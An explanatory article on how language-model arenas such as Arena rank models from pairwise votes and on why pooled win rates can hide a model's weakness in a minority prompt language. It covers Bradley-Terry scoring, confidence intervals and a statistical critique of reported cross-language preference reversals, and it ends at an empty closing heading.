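# Worst-group performance in language-model arenas, by prompt language and voter group

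## How arenas rank models and what worst-group performance means

A language-model arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the one they prefer. The site pools the votes and publishes a leaderboard of the models. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, which the research organisation LMSYS launched in 2023 and which is now run as a company. These votes matter because many requests to language models, such as writing a cover letter or giving advice on a dispute with a landlord, have no single correct answer.

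Voters differ in the language they write in, their age, their country and what they want from an answer. A model can win most of its comparisons overall but lose most of those in one language, and someone who reads only the leaderboard can't tell. Worst-group performance shows this weakness because it is the model's lowest win rate across groups of votes.

### One vote, from prompt to ballot

A visitor to Arena types in their own prompt. The site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor may continue the conversation with both before voting for one of four options, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. If the visitor keeps chatting, the site draws a new pair for the next response, according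 to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, who designed the site, write in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that they preferred comparisons to absolute marks because it is hard to get a large crowd to apply the same grading standard.

Arena excludes some votes from its rankings. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, those votes don't count, nor do any cast after the models' names are revealed. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes further filters. One reduces the number of frequently repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of votes. Another removes conversations in which the visitor tried to make a model reveal its identity (under 4%). Since September 2025, a third has removed voters whose pattern of choices looks arbitrary.

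In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site had converted into battles midway, so votes from 2025 include none of this kind. The prompts in these chats are longer and harder on average, and are more often about coding. The votes also have two new biases, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model had been answering before the conversion. Arena now corrects for both.

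### From votes to a ranking

A plain tally of wins would mislead, because models do not all meet the same opponents. A weak model that mostly met weaker ones would look strong. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each language model one strength score, s, and derives every win probability from the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

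Two models with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of winning. Arena's software finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. It counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, a convention set out in LMSYS's blog post *Chatbot Arena* (2023). The post also explains why the site stopped using its original method, the Elo system familiar from chess, which updates ratings after each game. Chess players improve and decline, so Elo gives recent games more weight. Most language models on the site are fixed versions, and LMSYS had the full record of votes, so it made more sense to fit all the votes at once and ignore their order.

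The chess scale survived the change of method. Arena multiplies the fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000, a step it describes as "purely cosmetic". On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(R_A − R_B)/400)

where R is the published rating. A lead of 50 points then means a 57% win rate, 100 points 64% and 400 points 91%. The base of the exponent is easy to get wrong. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, put a 50-point gap at 53%, although the scale they define gives 57%; their figure is what comes out if e takes the place of 10.

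Leads at the top of the list are much smaller than 400 points. LMArena's open-source ranking package, *Arena-Rank*, includes sample output based on votes cast between April and July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first with 1,124 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash tenth with 1,061. By the formula, the first model would beat the tenth in 59% of comparisons and the runner-up, an earlier preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 54%. Because these margins are so small, a group of voters could reverse the order of two leading models without having unusual preferences.

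The ratings also have sampling error. Arena gives each rating a confidence interval and uses the intervals to calculate each model's "rank spread", the best and worst positions compatible with them. The runner-up in the 2025 sample had an interval from 1,082 to 1,114. Only the leader's interval was entirely above that range, and four lower-ranked models had intervals that overlapped the runner-up's, so the runner-up could have ranked anywhere from second to sixth among those ten models.

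Arena shows new and leading models more often than others and lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. To keep frequent pairs of models from dominating, Arena weights each vote in inverse proportion to how often its pair came up when computing the ranking. This does not correct for imbalances among voters, so a language that supplies most of the votes keeps most of the influence.

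### What a single score leaves out

The Bradley-Terry model gives each language model a single score, which is a strong assumption. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, it implies odds of 4 to 1 for A over C, regardless of how A and C perform against each other. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this rule on 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 and found that it fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Correcting for such cases barely changed the order of the leaderboard but did affect the odds between particular models, which is a reason to prefer head-to-head votes, where there are enough of them, over rates inferred from ratings.

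When groups differ, their pooled votes can also break the rule, even if each group's votes follow it. For example, two groups of equal size might vote on A, B and C. In the first group, A beats B in 90% of votes, and B and C are level. In the second, A and B are level, and B beats C in 90% of votes. Each group's scores then imply that A beats C in 90% of votes. If that is true in both groups, it is also true of the pooled votes. But A beats B in 70% of the pooled votes and B beats C in 70%, and a single set of scores fitted to those two results would predict that A beats C in only 84%. Bakshi and colleagues name differences between voters as one possible cause of the misfit they found, though they cannot tell from their data whether the cause is this or two answers being alike.

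### Pooled and worst-group win rates

A group, g, is a subset of the votes between models A and B, defined by the language of the prompt or by a trait of the voter, such as age or country. Arena's public data can be split only by language, because they include the language of each prompt but not who voted. Moondra and colleagues point out that one person may have cast many of the votes.

Write n_g for the number of votes in the group, n for the total, and p_g for A's win rate in the group, with ties as half a win. A's wins in the group then number n_g × p_g. Add these up over all groups, divide by n, and the result is A's pooled win rate:

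pooled win rate = Σ w_g p_g, where w_g = n_g / n

So the pooled win rate is an average of the groups' win rates, and each group's weight is its share of the votes. Nobody chose those weights. They reflect who happened to visit the site and how often they voted. The worst-group win rate dispenses with weights altogether:

worst-group win rate = min p_g, the lowest value over all groups

Some studies report margins instead of win rates. A margin is wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons, and it runs from −1 to 1. A win rate is one half plus half the margin, so a margin of 0.12 is the same result as a win rate of 56%.

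Both definitions need a stated opponent. If a model faces stronger opponents in one language than in another, its win rate will drop there for reasons unrelated to the language. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the minimum over both groups and opponents, which gives the win rate that a choice can guarantee in any group against any opponent. This guarantee can't exceed 50%, because the possible opponents include the choice itself, against which it wins half the time. A worst-group win rate of 45% is therefore close to the maximum under this definition, whereas 45% against one named opponent means more losses than wins.

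### How averaging hides a losing group

The following example shows how far a model's win rate in one prompt language can fall below its average. The win rates are invented, but the vote shares are the real ones for the four prompt languages in the 2025 Arena votes that Khalaf and colleagues analysed.

| Prompt language | Share of votes | A's win rate | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.5% | 56% | 44% |
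| Polish | 13.0% | 54% | 46% |
| Russian | 9.5% | 52% | 48% |
| Chinese | 6.9% | 35% | 65% |
| All votes | 100% | 53.9% | 46.1% |

(The shares add up to 99.9% because of rounding.)

A's pooled win rate is 0.705 × 56 + 0.130 × 54 + 0.095 × 52 + 0.069 × 35, or about 53.9%. A ranking from these votes alone would put A 27 points ahead of B. But A loses nearly two out of three votes on Chinese prompts, and a ranking from those votes alone would put B ahead by about 108 points. This is a preference reversal, in which two groups rank the same two models in opposite orders.

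The weight on Chinese is 0.069, so if A's win rate in Chinese fell from 35% to 25%, its pooled win rate would fall only from 53.9% to 53.2%, a drop that could easily be mistaken for noise. Even if A lost every Chinese vote, it would still win 51.5% overall. A developer who wants to climb the leaderboard therefore has an incentive to focus on English, where one extra point raises the pooled rate about as much as ten points in Chinese.

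The ranking also depends on the criterion. A ranks higher on the pooled figure, but B ranks higher on worst-group win rate, with 44% (in English) against A's 35% (in Chinese). Even a mild change of weights can reverse the pooled ranking. If each of the four languages counted equally, A's average would be 49.3% and B would be slightly ahead.

### Where the worst-group criterion comes from

In machine learning, the worst-group criterion grew out of distributionally robust optimisation, a family of training methods that seek the model with the lowest error on the least favourable of several plausible mixes of data, rather than on the mix in the training set. Khalaf and colleagues draw on that literature, including 2021 work by John Duchi and Hongseok Namkoong, and apply the idea to choosing among models that are already trained.

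Judging models by worst-group performance resembles maximin reasoning in ethics, which ranks arrangements by how the worst-off fare under each. The best-known form of this reasoning is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where social and economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. The parallel is loose because a win rate is relative. A group in which A wins 35% of votes may be getting good answers from A and slightly better ones from B. Only the "both are bad" ballot option indicates absolute quality, and Moondra and colleagues, for example, leave those votes out of their analysis.

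### The case for averaging

If one model has to serve everyone, choosing the one with the higher pooled win rate gives more people the answer they prefer. Suppose the table above describes 1,000 votes. Switching from A to B would provide the preferred answer in about 21 more of the Chinese votes but about 99 fewer of the others. A is therefore the better choice if every vote counts equally, but the worst-group criterion favors B because it compares only the models' lowest win rates, 35% for A and 44% for B. B would still rank higher on this criterion if A won 64% of the votes in each of the other three languages, since B's lowest win rate would then be 36%.

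The other argument, which matters most for the evidence, is statistical. An average uses all the data. With 1,000 votes between A and B, the pooled win rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. For the 69 Chinese votes among them, the standard error is 5.7 points, so the 95% interval around A's 35% win rate runs from about 24% to 46%. That is still clearly a loss, but real pairs of models seldom have 1,000 votes between them. The 2025 release that Bakshi and colleagues used holds 135,634 votes on 53 models, an average of 98 votes for each possible pair. A group with 7% of those votes has about seven per pair, so one changed vote would move its win rate by 14 points. Arena gives the same reason for adding the votes from converted chats, saying that more votes narrow the confidence intervals and settle the ranks sooner.

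Picking the lowest of several noisy win rates introduces a downward bias, because the lowest tends to come from a group whose measured rate was low by chance. Suppose two models are equally good in each of four groups, so every true win rate is 50%, and each measured win rate has a standard error of 5 points. The lowest of the four will be about 45% on average, even though no group is worse off. A reported worst-group win rate should therefore be checked on new votes or corrected for this bias before it is treated as evidence that a group is badly served.

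Averaging is not neutral. It favors the typical voter, and the typical voter on a public website may not resemble the people who will use the model. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, address this by keeping the average but changing the weights. Their arena, HUMAINE, recruits participants by demographic group and weights them to match US and UK census figures. This corrects the mix of voters but gives small groups no special protection, since a group with a small share of the population still gets a small weight. For someone choosing a model for one known group, such as a company whose customers all write in Chinese, the right number is that group's own win rate rather than the average or the minimum, provided there are enough votes to estimate it.

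### Two meanings of "frontier"

Research on these questions uses "frontier" in two senses. One is a frontier set, the unranked set of models that a selection rule keeps as best. In the example, a rule that keeps every model that wins in at least one language would keep both A and B, while a rule that keeps only the pooled winner would keep A. The set depends on the rule and on the groups. It can grow when the rule includes results for the worst-off group, because a model that is mediocre on average may be the strongest available in a particular language.

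A cost-performance frontier is a curve showing the highest win rate a buyer can guarantee at each level of spending. Khalaf and colleagues plot the guaranteed win rate in the worst-off language against the expected cost per million input tokens (the chunks of text by which providers bill), and they let the buyer split requests among several models. A model can belong to the frontier set when the budget is unlimited but receive no requests when the budget is tight.

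## The public Arena leaderboard, its voters and its separate language rankings

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on its text leaderboard from 9,241,799 votes. When the site was three months old, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) counted about 53,000 votes on 22 models. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) gave a total of 4,722,035 votes on 5 December 2025, so almost half of the growth since the 2023 count came in the past year. By Arena's count of 18 November 2026, the total was still rising by about 12,600 votes a day.

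The Arena leaderboard has separate rankings for languages including English, Chinese, Russian, Japanese, German, Spanish and French. Each ranking uses only the votes on prompts in that language.

### Who votes, and in which languages

Arena publishes very little about its voters. In 2023 LMSYS counted 53,000 votes from 19,000 IP addresses, an average of just under three each. The vote data released in 2025 don't identify voters, but they include a number for each session, so a researcher can group the votes from one session but can't link a voter's separate sessions.

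Voters are also self-selected, and one popular model can change who votes. In August 2025, a Google image model nicknamed "nano-banana" attracted many visitors who wanted to generate images. Some entered their requests in comparisons between models that couldn't generate them. Arena had to write filters to remove these votes, first from its image-understanding leaderboard and then from its text leaderboard.

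According to LMArena (2025), prompts in mid-2025 came in more than 100 languages, and slightly more than half were in English. English has a higher share in the earlier example, 70.5%, because that example counts only four languages. The same four-language shares imply that Russian made up about 7% of all votes in that period. Russian accounts for 10.9% of all votes Arena had counted by November 2026, so its share must have been higher at other times. LMArena tracks the language mix as a seven-day average going back to the start of 2024.

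Some apparent changes in the prompts come from relabelling. The share classed as "instruction following" fell sharply in 2025, largely because LMArena replaced the AI model that assigns the label. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports a test in which 57% of the prompts the old model put in this category belonged there, compared with 89% for the new model. The new model also missed 30% of the prompts that did belong, while the old one missed 11%.

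Conversation length can also affect the rankings. In the newer interface, about 30% of votes come from visitors who have already voted in the same session, and one session ran to 118 votes. After each vote, the winning answer becomes part of the conversation that the next two models see. LMArena found that counting these later votes lowered every Gemini model's score and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. If people who write in one language tend to have longer conversations, that language's ranking could differ from the English one even if tastes were the same.

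### Adjusting for style

Voters may reward an answer for being long or neatly formatted. To separate this from the rest of an answer's appeal, Arena's style control adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + βz))

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, measured by their length in tokens and their use of formatting such as headings, lists and bold type. With several features, βz is a sum with one coefficient for each. The software estimates the coefficients and the models' scores together from the votes. If A and B have equal scores but A's longer answers make βz equal to 0.2, A will win 55% of the votes and the leaderboard will still show a tie.

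Arena publishes its text rankings both with and without this adjustment for style. In August 2025 it went back to the ordinary model for its search leaderboard because style had a different effect there. The choice matters for worst-group performance because a style-controlled score no longer translates directly into the share of people who preferred an answer. For example, if Japanese voters dislike a model because it rambles, the adjustment removes part of that dislike from the model's score.

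### The leading models overall and in Russian

Arena's Russian ranking of 22 November 2026 rests on 1,006,195 votes and covers 391 models. Thirteen models are in the top fifteen both there and overall, including these nine:

| Model | Overall place and score | Points behind leader | Russian place and score | Points behind leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1st, 1,527 | 0 | 1st, 1,549 | 0 |
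| Gemini 4 Argon | 2nd, 1,520 | 7 | 3rd, 1,532 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3rd, 1,512 | 15 | 2nd, 1,541 | 8 |
| Muse Wonder | 4th, 1,512 | 15 | 4th, 1,522 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5th, 1,507 | 20 | 9th, 1,508 | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6th, 1,504 | 23 | 8th, 1,514 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 7th, 1,503 | 24 | 12th, 1,504 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8th, 1,502 | 25 | 5th, 1,518 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11th, 1,498 | 29 | 7th, 1,515 | 34 |

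Only differences between scores are meaningful, so each model's distance from the leader can be compared across rankings, but its score can't. Carbon's 1,549 in Russian therefore doesn't mean that it does better in Russian than overall.

A model's rank can differ widely between leaderboards even when its distance from the leader barely changes. Gemini 3.7 Flash ranks sixth in Russian but outside the top fifteen overall. It trails the leader, Carbon, by 33 points in Russian and by at least 34 overall, where the fifteenth-place model has 1,493 points. The two gaps may therefore differ by only one point.

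Assuming Russian supplied the same share of both models' votes, the non-Russian votes, which are mostly in English, put Argon about 10 points ahead of Neon, while the Russian votes put Neon 9 points ahead. Either lead corresponds to a win rate of only about 51%.

These lists give no confidence intervals, but older tables allow a rough estimate of them. In December 2025, the new models at the top of the overall list had between 8,000 and 14,000 votes each and intervals of ±7 or ±8. If today's leaders have similar vote counts, about 900 to 1,500 of each model's votes are Russian. Models with that many votes in the German and Japanese tables have intervals between ±16 and ±23.

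If the errors in two scores are independent, the margin of error for the gap between them is about 1.4 times that of either score alone, or about ±10 points overall and ±25 or more in Russian. Carbon's lead over Argon is within that margin in both lists, and so is the change in order between Argon and Neon. Carbon's lead over Opus 5.5 is larger than the margin in both lists. That lead grows from 20 points overall to 41 in Russian, but the increase is too small to be sure of.

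Averaging over several models reduces the error. Among models in the top fifteen both overall and in Russian, the four from Google lead the seven from Anthropic by an average of 12 points overall and 26 in Russian. The 14-point increase is about as large as its margin of error, so it is only weak evidence that Russian-language voters may like Google's models more than voters overall do, and is worth checking against the votes.

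### Smaller languages

The rankings for other languages are based on far fewer votes. The latest dated ones with intervals are older, so they are more useful for showing how precise such rankings are than for identifying today's best model. The Japanese table is undated and comes from a copy archived on 3 October 2026.

| Ranking | Date | First place | Second place | Leader's possible places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
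| Overall | 5 Dec 2025 | Google, 1,491 ±7 (13,801 votes) | xAI, 1,481 ±7 (14,412) | 1–2 |
| Spanish | 15 Dec 2025 | xAI, 1,504 ±33 (402) | Google, 1,494 ±31 (427) | 1–12 |
| French, without style control | 21 Dec 2025 | Baidu, 1,503 ±47 (179) | Google, 1,502 ±31 (425) | 1–38 |
| German | 31 Mar 2026 | OpenAI, 1,518 ±47 (171) | Google, 1,514 ±23 (758) | 1–30 |
| Japanese | by 3 Oct 2026 | Anthropic, 1,542 ±46 (200) | Anthropic, 1,524 ±27 (538) | 1–25 |

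In LMArena's overall ranking in December 2025, a Google model scored 10 points higher than an xAI model. In the Spanish ranking, an xAI model was 10 points ahead of a Google model, but that lead was well within the confidence intervals. The Spanish ranking was based on 59,858 votes, about 1% of the overall number, and the French ranking on 52,096.

In LMArena's French ranking, a model from the French company Mistral is in fifth place with a score of 1,479 ±25, an interval compatible with any place from first to fortieth. Its rank is therefore weak evidence that French speakers prefer a French model. In the Japanese ranking, the top ten models are within 44 points of one another, which is less than the ±46 margin on the leader's score.

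Waiting for more votes won't easily solve this, because new models replace the leaders long before they collect enough votes in a language the size of German or Japanese. Judging by the intervals in the overall ranking, it takes about 14,000 votes per model to distinguish two models that are 10 points apart. Arena's German ranking had 116,710 votes spread over 245 models, and no model had more than 5,672. In the Japanese ranking, the most votes for any model was 3,650. Moondra and colleagues fit rankings for 116 languages from a much smaller set of votes.

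Larger differences between models can exceed the scores' margins of error. In the overall ranking of November 2026, Meta's Llama 3 70B is 316th and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, also from 2024, is 328th. In Russian, Haiku is 305th and Llama 337th. In the Japanese table, where the two models can be identified by developer, licence and price, Haiku scores 1,172 ±17 and Llama 1,083 ±16. The intervals are far apart, and with an 89-point gap Llama would win only about 37% of comparisons with Haiku on Japanese prompts. In German the gap is 20 points and the intervals overlap.

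The overall ranking places Llama above a model that Japanese-language voters clearly prefer. Llama's loss among these voters is much too large to be chance, but pooling votes across languages hides it. Both models are long out of date, and this doesn't show that today's leaders have a weakness of the same size.

### Private tests, unequal sampling and retired models

The ranking also depends on which models Arena shows, and how often. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Singh and several co-authors work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

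Their best-known finding is that some developers could privately test several unreleased versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has an interval of ±8, the highest score will be about 8 points above the model's true level on average, which is more than Carbon's current lead over Argon.

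Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed proprietary models more often than open ones and retired fewer of them. They estimate that 19.2% of the site's data went to Google, 20.4% to OpenAI, and 29.7% to 83 open-weight models combined, which anyone can download. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A developer with more Arena data can therefore tune a model to the prompts that Arena's visitors type, about half of which are in English.

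Of the arguments in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the one about retired models is the most important for comparisons between languages. The paper reports that Arena had stopped, or almost stopped, showing 205 of 243 models without announcing it, while its official list of retired models had 47 names. A retired model keeps its old votes, and the Bradley-Terry model treats them as if they came from the same conditions as new ones. That assumption fails if the mix of prompts has changed since.

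For example, suppose an old model and a new one are identical, and each wins 60% of English comparisons and 40% of all others against a third model that stays on the site throughout. The old model collects its votes when 80% of prompts are in English, so it wins 56% of its comparisons. By the time the new one arrives, English has fallen to 50% of prompts, so it wins 50%. The two are never compared directly, and the ranking puts the old model 42 points ahead. On the real site, where many models overlap in time, the error would usually be smaller. Ranking each language separately removes the error caused by changes in the language mix, but it produces the wide intervals described above, and shifts in topic or difficulty within a language can still cause the same kind of error.

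LMArena replied within days. It said that any developer could submit models, and that submitting more than a rival did not treat the rival unfairly. It also said that publishing scores for models the public couldn't use made no sense, and objected that the 112% gain came from an automated test rather than human votes. An AI judge does score ArenaHard, so the experiment shows that Arena data help on Arena-like prompts, but not how many places a developer would gain on the leaderboard.

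Arena has since changed some of its practices. From September 2025, it has marked scores as "preliminary" for models it first tested anonymously, until enough votes arrive after their public release. These new votes remove the effect of luck in picking the best of many versions, but not the advantage of training on Arena's prompts. Arena also publicly lists retired models on GitHub.

### The 2025 vote release

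Researchers need individual votes to study groups of voters, and the main public source is LMArena's "140k" dataset, released in July 2025. It contains 135,634 votes on 53 models from the 100 days between 17 April and 25 July 2025. Each row has the names of the two models, the full conversation, the result, the session number, the vote's place in the session, and labels for the prompt's type and language. Arena later released the full history of its published leaderboards, which shows how a language's ranking changed over time but contains scores, not individual votes.

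Two features of the release affect any comparison between groups. First, the interface changed on 27 May 2025, partway through the data, to let visitors keep voting within one conversation, so votes from before and after that date were collected differently. Second, votes from one session are not independent, because they usually come from one person on one topic. Treating them as independent makes intervals too narrow, especially in languages with few votes, where a single long session can supply a noticeable share of the total.

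A language label also can't be used to infer anything about the voter with certainty. A prompt in Russian may come from Moscow, Almaty or Berlin, and one in English from almost anywhere. The model rankings in the release are already out of date. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the ranking computed from votes of that period but was 95th overall in November 2026.

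## Four prompt languages in the 2025 Arena votes

In February 2026, Khalaf and colleagues used the 2025 vote release to measure how often people writing in different languages prefer different models. They kept the four most common prompt languages and reduced the 53 models to 23 so that most pairs would have enough head-to-head votes. That left 37,109 votes: 26,172 on English prompts, 4,842 on Polish, 3,530 on Russian and 2,565 on Chinese.

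Khalaf and colleagues conclude that "preferences vary sharply across groups". In their data, English-language voters and other voters rank some pairs of models in opposite orders. But the less-used prompt languages have so few votes per pair that sampling error alone could have produced the listed reversals.

### How the reversal rate works

Take two models, A and B, and draw two of the votes between them at random. Each vote belongs to a language, and each language prefers whichever model won more of its votes. The reversal rate is the probability that the two languages drawn prefer different models. If languages that prefer A supply a share a of the pair's votes, and languages that prefer B supply a share b, then:

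reversal rate = 2ab

The factor of 2 is there because either side's language can come up first.

The pair with the highest rate is Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 won in English (54 votes), while Gemini won in Polish (17), Russian (10) and Chinese (5), which together account for 32 of the 86 votes. The rate is 2 × (54/86) × (32/86) = 0.467, the figure that Khalaf and colleagues report. Their written definition requires the two languages to be distinct, which would give 85% for this pair, but the published figures match draws in which both votes can come from the same language.

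Calculated this way, the rate can't exceed 50%, which it reaches when the two sides have equal numbers of votes, so 46.7% is close to the maximum. Within each language, the rate takes into account only which model won, not the margin. It therefore doesn't show how strongly the languages differ, and 46.7% doesn't mean that nearly half the voters disagreed with the rest. Suppose Opus 4 won the English votes by 28 to 26. If two of its voters had chosen Gemini instead, Gemini would have won in all four languages and the rate would have fallen to zero. If Opus 4 had won all 54 English votes, the rate would still have been 46.7%.

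### The five most reversed pairs

The five highest rates run from 42% to 47%. In all five pairs, English preferred one model while Polish and Chinese preferred the other:

| Preferred in English | Preferred in Polish and Chinese | English votes | Polish votes | Russian votes | Chinese votes | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 54 | 17 | 10 | 5 | 46.7% |
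| Gemma 3 (Google) | Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 64 | 13 | 13 | 8 | 45.3% |
| Mistral Medium (Mistral) | Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 127 | 30 | 14 | 19 | 44.3% |
| o4 Mini (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 115 | 28 | 11 | 10 | 41.9% |
| Sonnet 3.7 (Anthropic) | Qwen3 30B (Alibaba) | 64 | 20 | 8 | 10 | 41.5% |

Russian sided with Polish and Chinese in the first four pairs and with English in the fifth.

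Khalaf and colleagues observe that the largest reversals usually set English against other languages. The formula makes this almost inevitable, because English supplies 70.5% of the votes. A pair of models with average vote shares scores 42% if English-language voters disagree with the other three groups, 35% if Polish- and Russian-language voters disagree with English- and Chinese-language voters, and only 13% if Chinese-language voters disagree with everyone else. However large the margin by which Chinese-language voters rejected a model that everyone else liked, the pair would not come near the top of the list. This is a serious weakness in a measure meant to reveal badly served groups, because the smallest group counts least, as it does in a pooled ranking.

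The order of the first four pairs does not indicate how strong the disagreement is either. In all four, only English differs from the other languages. The pairs differ only in English's share of the votes, which rises from 63% in the first pair to 70% in the fourth.

### How many reversals chance would produce

Twenty-three models form 253 pairs. Dividing the votes evenly among them shows how little evidence there is for each pair outside English:

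| Prompt language | Average votes per pair | Standard error of a win rate near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| English | 103 | 4.9 points |
| Polish | 19 | 11.4 points |
| Russian | 14 | 13.4 points |
| Chinese | 10 | 15.7 points |

The standard error of a measured win rate of 50% is √(0.25/n), where n is the number of votes. With ten votes, the 95% interval extends about 31 percentage points in each direction. A model that truly wins 55% of comparisons has a 38% chance of losing most of nine votes.

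In four pairs, English stands alone against the other three languages and the rate is at least 41.5%, the lowest in the table. Chance alone would produce more such pairs. If every pair were evenly matched in every language, each language's preference would be a coin toss, and the four tosses would have 16 equally likely outcomes. English stands alone in two of them, so it would do so in about 32 of the 253 pairs. In roughly half of those, English's share of the votes would be low enough to give a rate of at least 41.5%. That makes about 16 pairs, or about 11 after setting aside pairs with an exact tie in some language.

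The real votes contain fewer of these reversals than coin tosses would, probably because many pairs aren't evenly matched and a clearly better model tends to win in every language. A fairer benchmark assumes that each pair has a favorite with the same true win rate in all four languages. If the favorite's true win rate is 55%, sampling error gives English a different winner from the other three languages in about 8% of pairs. That is about 20 pairs, and about ten of them would have a rate as high as those in the table. If the favorite's true win rate is 60%, this happens in about 2% of pairs, or five pairs, and two or three of them would have a rate that high.

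The observed four lies between these two results, and win rates of 55% to 60% are ordinary on Arena. In the ranking computed from votes of that period, the top-ranked model's predicted win rate against the tenth-ranked model was 59%. The list of five pairs is therefore about what one would expect if language made no difference. That doesn't rule out real differences, because a list of winners is a poor way to detect them.

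Khalaf and colleagues list the winner and the number of votes in each language but not the win rates, so their table can't show whether the difference between languages for any single pair is larger than luck would explain. The best candidate is Mistral Medium against Llama 4 Maverick, which has the most votes. It has 127 votes in English and 63 in Polish, Russian and Chinese combined, so the difference between the two win rates has a standard error of 7.7 points. To be convincing, that difference would need to be at least 15 points if the pair had been chosen in advance. If the pair had been found by searching 253 pairs for the largest reversals, the threshold would be about 29 points, because a search that wide will turn up some large differences by luck. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4, the corresponding thresholds are 22 and 41 points.

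They also found that no model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in the pooled votes, which limits how large o4 Mini's lead over it in English could be. If Gemini won 60% of the 49 votes in the other three languages, o4 Mini can't have won more than about 54% of the 115 English votes, or Gemini would have lost overall. That is within one standard error of an even split.

### A check against Arena's Russian ranking

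Russian offers a rough check, because Arena's Russian ranking of November 2026 uses about a million votes where Khalaf and colleagues had 3,530. It contradicts the 2025 result in three of the five pairs:

| Preferred in Russian in the 2025 votes | Opponent | Russian votes in 2025 | Places in Arena's 2026 Russian ranking | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Opus 4 | 10 | 203rd and 118th | No |
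| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 | 13 | 240th and 200th | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Medium | 14 | 240th and 177th | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4 Mini | 11 | 80th and 193rd | Yes |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Qwen3 30B | 8 | 191st and 262nd | Yes |

The three contradicted pairs are in the same order in the Russian ranking as in the 2025 English votes, so the reversal disappears. Khalaf and colleagues name the "thinking" version of Opus 4 in their text and the ordinary version in their table, but this doesn't affect the result, because the thinking version, 98th in Russian, is also ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

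The two sources measure slightly different things. A model's Arena rank depends on its results against all its opponents, including votes from other periods, and Arena may have adjusted the scores for style. Russian-language voters could still prefer Gemini 2.0 Flash to Opus 4 in direct comparisons, but ten votes are weak evidence for that when a much larger sample suggests the opposite. A researcher could use Arena's published ranking history to repeat this check for Chinese and for the months when people cast the 2025 votes.

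### Evidence for real differences

Prompt language sometimes changes which model people prefer. For instance, the gap between Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B in Arena's Japanese ranking is too large to be due to chance. The 2025 votes very likely contain some differences of this sort.

The five pairs also show some consistency. Both Gemini models lost in English and won in the other three languages. Both Anthropic models won in English and lost in Polish and Chinese. Llama 4 Maverick lost in English and won elsewhere against two different opponents. If the direction of each reversal were random, these three agreements would occur together one time in eight, which is suggestive at best for a pattern nobody predicted. Google's Gemma 3 won in English, so no simple rule about companies fits the results. Still, the contrast between Gemini and Claude has the same direction as the weak difference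 between Google's and Anthropic's newest models in the 2026 Russian ranking.

One person can create this kind of consistency. In a long session, a visitor rarely votes twice on the same pair of models but can vote once on each of many pairs. One Polish-speaking visitor who likes Gemini's style could therefore tilt several pairs towards Gemini.

Another possible cause is follow-up votes, which hurt the Gemini models and help Sonnet 3.7. LMArena found that they also lowered o4 Mini's score and raised Llama 4 Maverick's. Every pair in the list includes at least one of these models. If English-language visitors cast more follow-up votes than others, Gemini 2.0 Flash would do worse in English and Sonnet 3.7 better, as they did. But Llama 4 Maverick would also do better in English, when in fact it did worse, so follow-up votes can't explain the whole pattern.

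The prompts differ too. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a page describing the release, prompts almost never recur from one pair of models to another. Ten Chinese votes on a pair are therefore likely to concern ten different requests, which may have no counterparts in English. If three are about code, a model that is good at code may win in Chinese for that reason.

Mixtures of models chosen to protect the worst-off group did better for that group on votes that weren't used to choose the mixtures. This is the best evidence that the differences persist, although mixing models can also help simply because it relies less on any one noisy result.

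### Tests that could settle the question

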